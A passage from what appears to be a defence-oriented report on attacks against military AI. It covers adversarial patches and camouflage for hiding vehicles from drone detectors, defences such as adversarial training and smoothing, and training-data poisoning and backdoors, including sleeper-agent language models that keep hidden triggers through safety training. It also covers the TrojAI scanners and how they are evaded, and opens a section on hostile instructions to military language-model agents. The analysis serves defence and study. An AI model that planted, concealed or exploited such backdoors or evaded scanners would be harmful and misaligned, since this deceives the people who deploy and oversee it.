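An intruder who could edit pixels directly on the video server would probably have far more destructive options, as Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They suggest one realistic exception, in which an attacker intercepts images as they pass from the service that collects them to another that analyses them. Encryption and authentication are good defences against that. Conventional security therefore usually forces an evader to work on physical objects, which is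 much harder than editing pixels.

### Printed patches on real vehicles

An attacker who prints a patch for a vehicle roof controls only that part of the picture, and cannot choose the camera's height, angle or lighting. The usual solution is to optimise the pattern p over many conditions at once:

maximise the average of L(f(T(x, p), w), y) over many scenes x and random transformations T.

Each T pastes the pattern into a scene at a different size, rotation and brightness. Extra terms in the formula keep the colours printable and the pattern reasonably smooth.

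Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, trained patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, a common object detector. The patches worked in digital images. On aerial photographs of cars, a large patch cut mean average precision, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, from 0.45 to zero, while an unoptimised patch of the same size cut it only to 0.27. The team then printed patches up to four feet square and tested them in the California desert. They fixed the patches to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and shot 22 drone videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

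The printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, so the printing wasn't the problem. The team suspects that scale was. A patch 160 pixels wide, optimised on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, corresponds to a square 48 metres across, but the team printed it at 1.2 metres. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. A careful attacker would avoid some of these problems, since the team had trained only one patch to withstand changes of size, although that patch did no better than the rest.

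*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports more success against a car detector. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives detailed figures, but its table of physical results cites the earlier paper, so the two should probably count as one field test. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. They put a printed sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on car roofs and filmed from a building at about 40 metres and a drone at about 60. The detector's average confidence that it was seeing an object fell to between 20 and 34 percent of normal in the street scene and between 21 and 75 percent in the car park. A vehicle disappears from the map only if the detector's confidence drops below the threshold the operator has set.

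Part of a roof patch's effect comes from simply covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the optimised patch cut mean average precision from 56 to 6 percent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent, which is 72 percent of the optimised patch's effect. Measured by the reduction in confidence, which Woo and Lee prefer, the random pattern had 40 percent of the optimised patch's effect. A plain tarpaulin might therefore achieve a good part of what an optimised patch does.

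In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured which colours their printer could produce, optimised roof decals within that range, and compared them with unoptimised decals of the same size on simulated drone images. The optimised pattern caused each of the four object detectors to miss at most an extra 2.6 percent of vehicles. Some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were much easier to fool. The team also printed decals for two toy vehicles and took 21 usable pairs of photographs with and without them. None of the 21 attacks succeeded, but at 95 percent confidence that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/21)), so the test could not rule out the 12.1 percent rate from the simulation.

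### What distance, angle and weather take away

Distance hurts the attacker because the camera averages fine detail away. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed have 256 dots along each 2-metre side. If one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the number of dots that fall within its width is

256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2.

The whole decal is then about 36 pixels wide, and only its coarser shapes reach the model. In tests against one segmentation model, the decal's success rate when seen from nearly overhead fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. The rate also fell with camera angle, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Lighting mattered less, with rates between 11 and 17 percent from morning to evening.

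These heights depend on the lens, because a longer one puts more pixels on the vehicle and restores detail that both the detector and the pattern rely on. A surveillance drone high above a road may never resolve the pattern, but an attack drone diving at the vehicle will resolve it in the last seconds of flight, when the drone may depend most on its detector. None of these experiments tested a diving drone.

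Bad weather makes vehicles harder to detect with or without a patch. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes cut the detector's accuracy on images without a patch from 56 to 34 percent. A roof patch trained on the same effects reduced the detector's confidence less, but its accuracy slightly more, than a patch trained without them.

The attack also becomes much less effective when one pattern must work for every view. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate, unprintable pattern to each of 24 images, the segmentation model missed 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. With a single unprintable pattern for all the images, it missed 6.5 percent, and with the printable version, 3 percent. Pictures of vehicles vanishing around a small sticker may come from patterns fitted to one image, which a crew in the field could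 not use.

On this evidence, a printed patch is an unreliable way to hide a vehicle from a surveillance drone. But none of the teams had a state's resources or attacked a detector in military service.

### Camouflage and decoys

Covering the whole object gives the attacker more area to work with. The 2026 paper *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage. It comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute that also works on defence. Each pattern starts from 256 coloured points, and every spot on it takes the colour of the nearest point. The researchers optimised only the points' positions and kept a fixed set of printable colours. On computer-generated people wearing one such pattern, a detector's average precision was 0.26, against 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colours. Recolouring the design largely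 removed the effect, so mud, fading or a badly mixed dye might do the same. The researchers did not print or photograph any clothing.

Researchers have tested comparable patterns for vehicles mostly in simulators and on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes real-world tests on 1:24 scale cars. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), patterns that a crew could realistically apply worked less well than unrestricted ones, but also changing the vehicle's shape made up most of the difference.

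Hartnett and colleagues argue that an AI-specific trick deserves attention only if it works at least about as well as a cheap one. Paint, nets and dummies set a high standard. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. Making a good decoy doesn't require knowing the model's weights. The decoy presents the features that a detector learned to associate with a launcher, and it can also fool a human analyst.

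### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's. For each training picture, the program first searches for the worst permitted change, then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over w the sum of max L(f(xᵢ + δ, w), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all |δ| ≤ ε.

Adversarial training takes several times longer than normal training because every step includes an attack. It also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In a 2018 paper, Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A normally trained model classified 95.2 percent of clean pictures correctly but only 3.5 percent of attacked ones, while an adversarially trained model classified 87.3 percent of clean pictures and 45.8 percent of attacked ones correctly. Later work raised accuracy on attacked pictures by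 using larger models and more data, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74 percent in 2024.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on clean pictures depends on how often attacks occur. With the 2018 figures, the adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy has altered more than about 16 percent of the pictures, because it loses 7.9 points on clean pictures and gains 42.3 on attacked ones. Few surveillance feeds are likely to reach that level. But an enemy will presumably use these attacks to protect its launchers and command vehicles, so a missed attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error. The calculation should therefore weight mistakes by their consequences, and developers need help from the system's users to do that.

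A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bright patch on one part of the picture. Woo and Lee recommend training on physically realistic patches placed on and around vehicles. The US Army trains its drone target-recognition models on images from varied environments to help them spot hidden or camouflaged targets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. That should help against nets and foliage, but it is not the same as training against a pattern optimised to defeat the model.

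### Randomised smoothing and what it guarantees

Randomised smoothing is one of the few defences with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. A small change to the original picture by an attacker only slightly alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority of the model's answers.

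If the most common answer has probability at least pA and the runner-up at most pB, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

R measures the total size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an R of 0.64 changes each colour value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the patch can change the picture by up to √7,500, or about 87, which is 135 times the guaranteed radius. Even turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds that radius. The guarantee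 is sound for faint digital changes, but it does not cover a printed patch.

Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify one image. At 30 frames a second, that would require running the model three million times a second. A drone could use far fewer copies with a much weaker guarantee, but the noise would still obscure small or distant vehicles.

Other methods offer guarantees specifically against patches. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, masks different parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one mask hides the patch. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it guaranteed correct answers for 62 percent of pictures against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. In an aerial image, however, a mask large enough to hide a decal on a truck's roof may also hide most of the truck.

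Simpler defences look for suspicious areas and smooth or paint over them. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that realistic printed decals would be harder for some of these defences to find because they have less fine detail than digital patches, but they did not test this. In video, a patch may suppress the detector in some frames and not others, so software could flag a vehicle that keeps appearing and disappearing on an open road. Running the detector at several image sizes might also help, at least until attackers optimise for it, because resizing easily defeated the desert patches.

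### Several sensors and human checks

Printed ink changes what an ordinary camera records but does little to an engine's heat or a radar echo. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera or radar, therefore gives the attacker a second sensor to deceive. This helps most if deceiving one sensor doesn't make it more likely that the attacker will deceive the other, and if the software combines their results sensibly.

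Suppose a disguise hides a truck from a camera 30 percent of the time and, independently, from a thermal sensor 20 percent of the time. If the system reports anything that either sensor detects, it misses the truck only 6 percent of the time, but a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. If both sensors must detect the target, decoys are harder to build, but the system misses the truck 44 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). A surveillance system that should miss nothing and a weapon that should not fire at decoys therefore need different rules, even with the same sensors.

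Attackers can also deceive several sensors at once. The Fraunhofer researchers cite earlier work on clothing made with aerogel, an insulating material, that fools thermal detectors even when the wearer moves. Military nets have long reduced heat and radar signatures. Small drones often have room for little more than a camera. The aerial field tests described above all used ordinary colour cameras, so they did not test how well mixed sensors resist a determined attacker.

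Human review works better against some attacks than others. Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved because they can recognise an attack and correct the system. Someone who looks at the frame will probably notice a garish square on a truck's roof, though perhaps not a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. A false detection gives analysts a box to check, but nothing prompts them to look for a vehicle that the detector has missed. Commanders can therefore have analysts review random clips in which the detector found nothing. If they review 2 percent of such clips and a hidden launcher appears in 10, they have about an 18 percent chance of viewing at least one of those 10 (1 − 0.98¹⁰). That chance is low for any one launcher, but over many weeks the reviews could reveal that a disguise is working.

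### From GARD to SABER

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack. Its best-known products are testing tools. In 2021 DARPA publicised a set that included Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. It also included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that originated at IBM, which Hartnett and colleagues used to make their desert patches. *White paper* (2026), which discusses bringing civilian research into defence, cites GARD as evidence that people recognise the testing gap, and argues that testing a model only under normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves against an adversary.

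The tools did not show how well attacks work in the field. *SABER*, DARPA's page on its current Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness programme, states that "the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown." DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks complete systems in realistic settings.

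*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a plan for a red team to spend nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine trying to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. The vehicle may carry optical and thermal cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and GPS, while the drone has a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor. The team can combine printed patterns with hacking and radio interference, as long as the attack affects the AI. Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors and data links around it.

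Bastian's slides score the red team by

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C).

This R is unrelated to the smoothing radius. P is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. By the third experiment in each series, R should be 20 percent above its starting value. The team could reach that target without doing more damage. With equal weights, P at 0.8, and T and C both at 0.6, R is 1.5. If T and C fall to 0.4, R rises to 1.875, a 25 percent improvement, even though the vehicle drives as fast as before. Quicker, cheaper attacks do matter to a real enemy, but readers need to see P separately to judge the damage.

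The programme will also test different levels of attacker access, from full knowledge of the model to none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This should show how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. SABER will assess vulnerabilities and give feedback to the owners of the systems it attacks, but it will not develop defences.

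DARPA had published no SABER results by early December 2026, which is unsurprising given the schedule. BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems the same month. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If the 24-month schedule started in February, the ground-vehicle exercise would end in early 2027 and the drone exercise late that year. Participants will need DARPA's approval to publish, and much of the work is classified, so outsiders may learn only that the programme met its targets.

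### What secrecy adds

Conventional cyber defence cannot recognise a deceptive scene, but it can keep an attacker from learning which scenes would deceive the model. The weights are the most valuable secret, because an attacker who steals or captures them can work out deceptive scenes from the model itself instead of treating it as a black box. The training data, the choice of detector and its confidence threshold are also worth protecting.

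Shrestha and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much keeping a model secret protects it. They attacked two related segmentation models, testing each with a decal optimised for it and a decal optimised for the other. Without direct access to the target model, the attacker's gain over an unoptimised decal was 61 percent smaller on one model and 43 percent smaller on the other. These figures come from a single run per model, so they are only indicative. The Fraunhofer patterns transferred well. Although the researchers optimised them on one version of the YOLO detector, the patterns reduced average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across the versions tested, and by 0.18 on the most resistant version.

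Secrecy also prevents the attacker from testing a pattern against the real detector. Without that test, a crew has to guess whether the pattern works, and probably won't rely on it to protect a launcher without ordinary camouflage as well. But an armed force that lightly adapts a popular public model loses much of this advantage, because the enemy can download the original and test patterns on that. Hartnett and colleagues expect many practical systems to be built this way.

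## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who can influence a detector's training data can plant a weakness without seeing the model's weights, and can choose in advance the pattern that triggers it. An attacker who only prints a pattern for a launcher's roof has to exploit a weakness the detector already has. The planted trigger might be a plain white bar, coarse enough for a camera to resolve at distances where the fine detail of an optimised decal blurs.

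### How corrupted examples become a hidden behaviour

Suppose a developer has 20,000 training images of missile launchers, each with a correctly marked box. An attacker paints a white bar onto the launcher's roof in 300 of them and deletes the boxes from those images. Training adjusts the detector's weights to minimise total error. A detector that reports every launcher is marked wrong on the 300 altered images, while one that reports launchers unless they have a white bar is marked right on all 20,000. A large network can easily learn this exception, which makes the white bar the trigger of a backdoor.

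A careful attacker would also add correctly labelled pictures of buses and trucks with the same bar. Otherwise the detector might learn to ignore anything with a white bar, and testers would be more likely to notice that. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes models trained this way. It also shows a detector that boxes every zebra in a picture except the one with a small patch on it.

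Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they hardly ever contain the trigger. If a white bar happens to appear in three of 10,000 test images of launchers, a backdoor that works every time lowers the detection rate by 0.03 percentage points. For a detector that finds 95 percent of launchers, chance alone moves the result by about 0.4 points either way. Testers also can't find the marking by trial and error. A four-by-four grid of squares in eight colours allows 8¹⁶ patterns, or about 280 trillion, before anyone varies the size or position. Backdoors often respond to near matches as well, but this doesn't narrow the search enough to make it practical.

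### Protected datasets and public ones

Conventional cyber defence uses access controls, logs and a signed list of the images and labels, which together protect strongly against an intruder trying to edit those 300 images in the developer's own store. Its main gap is people with authorised access. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code. Having a second person independently label a sample helps protect against a dishonest labeller.

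An outsider can avoid all of these controls by placing corrupted material somewhere public and waiting for the developer to collect it. The attacker needs no stolen account and leaves no suspicious log entry. The file is already corrupted when the developer signs it, so its signature remains valid.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out in 2023 how cheaply an attacker could poison training data. Developers often distribute large image collections as lists of web links, and some of the linked domains expire. Whoever buys such a domain can serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. The researchers calculated that in 2022 about $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection, or roughly 40,000 images. Publishing a hash beside each link stops this attack, because a swapped picture no longer matches. But a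 hash does not help if the content was already poisoned when it was first collected. For example, someone could edit Wikipedia articles just before a scheduled snapshot, which would preserve the edits even if moderators removed them minutes later.

A military detector trained on an army's own drone footage learns from scenes that the enemy helps to create, although it has fewer outside contributors than a language model trained on the web. In one TrojAI round, the evaluators poisoned malware detectors by altering between 3 and 30 features of harmless PDF files. They left the files correctly labelled as harmless, which taught the detectors to pass malicious files with the same features. An enemy might try this by painting white bars on ordinary trucks for months while drones film them. Analysts would correctly label the trucks, and the detector might later mistake a launcher with a white bar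 for a truck. Access rules and label checks would not stop such an attack, but it is speculative, and a method that works on files could easily fail in the field.

### How many examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to express the difficulty of poisoning as a share of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need more material. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary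 text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In those tests, the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

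A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about the simplest kind, and the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to a vehicle detector. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Percentages are probably a poor safety margin for vehicle detectors too. A rule that limits each outside source to 0.1 percent of a dataset still lets one source supply 1,000 documents out of a million. A cap on the number of examples per source makes more sense, although an attacker can pose as several sources.

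Clean data can make poisoning work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small handwritten-digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier read only 9.8 percent of them as 7, so the patch had not become a general trigger. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5 percent. When the other digits had no patch, the figure stayed at 0.3 percent or less.

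The likely reason is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. They always contain both the patch and a digit from 0 to 4, so training can attribute the label 7 to either. The clean examples settle the question, because they show the same digits without the patch and without the label. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the strength B of the resulting backdoor:

B = 1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

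Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, B is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. In the corresponding experiment, a language model was trained on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. The 5,000 poisoned lists came with the user name Michael. Trained on those alone, the model never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it did so 72 percent of the time. The team chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the close match with the experiment is only weak evidence for the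 formula.

Developers who screen training data in batches can miss these backdoors. If they train a trial model on each new batch alone and accept the batch when the model behaves normally, both of these batches could have passed and still produced a backdoor once they were part of the full dataset. Anyone who looked at the labels would have caught the false 7s, but the number lists contained no German for a reviewer to find. A better check is to train one model on the existing data and another on the existing data plus the new batch, then compare them. This takes much more computation, and the testers still have to include the trigger in their comparison.

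Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and one tiny image network, with data they had built for the purpose. The effect also depends on the clean data being similar, because the German answers disappeared when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. But a developer of a launcher detector would add similar clean data.

### What TrojAI tested

If poisoned data gets through, the next chance to detect it is in the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors for buyers who receive a model without its training data. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models read road signs, detected objects, answered questions, played simple games and recognised malware. They ranged from networks with a few small layers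 to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams practised on a published set of models, then submitted scanning software, which ran on sealed government computers against models the teams had never seen.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. Most of the detection relied on two methods.

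Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. For instance, a backdoor that makes the model give one particular answer to any input containing the trigger tends to leave unusually large positive weights leading to that answer. The software summarises each layer with statistics such as its smallest, largest and average weight. A simple classifier then learns which combinations indicate a backdoor from models already known to be clean or backdoored. One team needed about ten minutes to process a whole round of small malware detectors.

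The need for known examples is a problem if an armed force's detector is one of a kind, because its developers would have to train a set of clean and deliberately backdoored versions for comparison. Twenty may be enough for small networks, but training a set of large ones would be a serious expense. Finding a backdoor is easier if the developers adapted a public model, because the scanner can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference. But adapting a public model gives up some of the secrecy that helps protect against evasion.

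Trigger recovery runs the attacker's search on the defender's side. Given some clean images xᵢ and a suspected wrong answer y′, such as "no launcher", the scanner looks for a small pattern p that produces the wrong answer on all of them:

minimise over p the sum of L(f(xᵢ + p, w), y′) + λ·area(p).

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large patterns. An evader uses nearly the same calculation to design a patch. The search should find something like the white bar on a backdoored detector, but only large or unreliable patterns on a clean one.

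The search is enormous for object detectors because the scanner doesn't know which vehicle, which wrong answer or which part of the picture is involved. Older tools took an average of 50 hours per model, but one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, finishes in a few hundred seconds by trying many possibilities for a few steps each and then concentrating on the promising ones.

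Reese and colleagues give these AUC scores for the two methods:

| Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classification, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

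The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to drones. In the first, every model used one of two designs and the same dataset. In the second, the designs and datasets varied, and the weight-analysis method's score fell from 0.96 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The 0.75 in the table is a different team's score. A buyer checking an unfamiliar object detector faces conditions like those in the second round, and so should rely mainly on trigger recovery.

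The usefulness of a scanner with an AUC of 0.93 depends on how common backdoors are. If the ratings of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, the scanner can catch 85 percent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 15 percent of clean ones. Half of the TrojAI models had backdoors, but if only one purchased model in 100 has one, a flagged model is still clean about 95 percent of the time, and a model that passes has a 0.2 percent chance of being backdoored. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, while a pass is useful evidence that the model is clean but not enough to clear it.

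### Where scanning fails

The perfect score for language models, which comes from 12 test models, needs the most caution. If six had backdoors, a scanner that guessed would rank them perfectly only once in 924 tries on average, so the score is unlikely to be luck. The scanner did so well because the backdoors were easy to find. Each one produced a fixed sentence, and the models had learned their triggers and responses so thoroughly that, given the first word, they tended to produce the rest. When prompted with "mercury", for example, one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

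The winning scanner, BAIT, uses this. It tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. The same method averaged 0.98 on a larger set of 125 models, which also had fixed responses. It probably would not find a backdoor without a fixed response, such as one that makes a model play down reports about a particular enemy unit. The TrojAI evaluators later used models closer to this case, which answered the question correctly and then added a newly generated advertisement. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

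Clean models also cause false alarms because they learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted triggers. ODSCAN found patches that worked more than half the time on detectors without a backdoor, while the triggers it recovered from backdoored detectors often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Because these ranges overlap, it had to add a second test based on the detector's confidence. The distinction may not matter much to the owner, since a small patch that reliably hides a launcher is a defect whether or not someone planted it.

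Scanners also often work poorly on models unlike those they were built for. NIST tested the software from each of three image rounds on models from the other two and found that much of it did well only in its own round, though some teams' later versions did better. Researchers in the programme also built a method called GRASP, which reshapes a backdoored model so that searches like the one above fail to find the trigger. A capable attacker can use the published scanners to practise evading detection.

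Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers in real use so far. Tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, although attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code. This suggests that backdoors are rare among public models, but it is weak evidence about a backdoor that an intelligence service prepared for one army's detector, since the service would have no reason to put it in a public repository.

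### Removing a backdoor

Once a scan finds something, the owner can throw the model away or try to repair it. TrojAI scored repairs by

F = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × U₁/U₀,

where A is the backdoor's success rate and U the model's normal accuracy, before (0) and after (1) the repair. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100 to 20 percent and keeps 90 percent of the accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Deleting suspicious weights scored only 0.52 on road-sign models and ruined many models that had no backdoor. The best listed method, which scored at least 0.94, corrects the model's internal signals while it runs. It required training on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and few owners will have such a collection. For language models, the best repair on the public scoreboard scored 0.52.

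Another option is further training on clean data, which weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. But in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The owner then sees fewer failures even though the backdoor remains. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. The dependable repair is to find the bad data, remove it and retrain from a clean starting point, which is possible only if someone kept records.

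### Records and controlled pipelines first

Those records should state where each image came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which software processed it, and include a hash from the day of collection. They help the owner spot changes that might otherwise go unnoticed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a dataset can change without any alteration to the training code, for example when a supplier cleans its data differently or an engineer changes a routing rule. Records also let the owner trace suspicious behaviour to a source and find every model that used a bad source. When researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a civilian dataset of five billion samples, nobody could list all the image generators built from it.

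Even complete records of the training data can't prove that a model was trained on it. With ordinary software, a reviewer can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. But training involves randomness, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers cannot reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so the hash of a weights file can't confirm that the file came from the listed data. The buyer has to trust whoever ran the training, or run it again in a controlled facility.

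Controlled collection also makes inspection practical. If 250 of a million images are poisoned, reviewers who check a random 1 percent have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). They may dismiss a single launcher without a box as a labeller's slip, so they should look for other errors from the same source or with the same marking. Inspection is much less likely to find poisoned text from the web. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, checking a random 10,000 gives about a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one.

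An armed force that trains its own detector should put provenance first, because it prevents some poisoning, makes more of it detectable and is the basis for any clean retraining. Scanning the model comes next, and matters most when the owner never saw the training data. Each can also catch problems that the other misses. For example, a label check would have found nothing wrong with the poisoned PDF files, but weight analysis scored 0.99 in that round.

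Monitoring during operation is the last chance to catch a backdoor. Some TrojAI teams blurred images to remove sharp-edged triggers, but blurring would not remove a broad white bar and might remove a distant vehicle. Others compared the model's response to each input with its responses to known clean inputs and rejected anything unusual. On a drone, sending such frames to an analyst is safer than dropping them, since a dropped frame hides the launcher just as the backdoor would. Where computing power allows, the owner can also run a second detector trained on data from different sources and log every vehicle that only one of them detects. To evade this check, an attacker would have to poison both datasets with the same trigger. If the log exposes a backdoor, the unit needs another detector that day, so the owner should keep an earlier version whose training data predates the suspect source.

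## Hostile instructions to language models and agents

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to reach the training data long before the model goes into service. Language models are easier to attack because they take instructions as ordinary text, and some of the text they process may come from the enemy. The US military has given more than half its workforce access to such models in under a year.

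### From GenAI.mil to classified networks

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. On 23 September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of them had used it, about 500,000 almost every day. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since the Pentagon's chief AI officer had already given it at the end of June, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title.

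Users have also built more than 100,000 agents on the platform. An agent is a language model that can call ordinary programs, known as tools, to search files, send messages or run code. It works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, and all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In May, the department signed agreements with eight companies for the classified networks (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). It was also preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). At the conference Harper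 covered, a senior official said the most advanced models would spread to SIPRNet, to the top-secret network JWICS and to special access programmes.

NATO's communications agency also uses OpenAI's models for network defence and has processed up to 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026).

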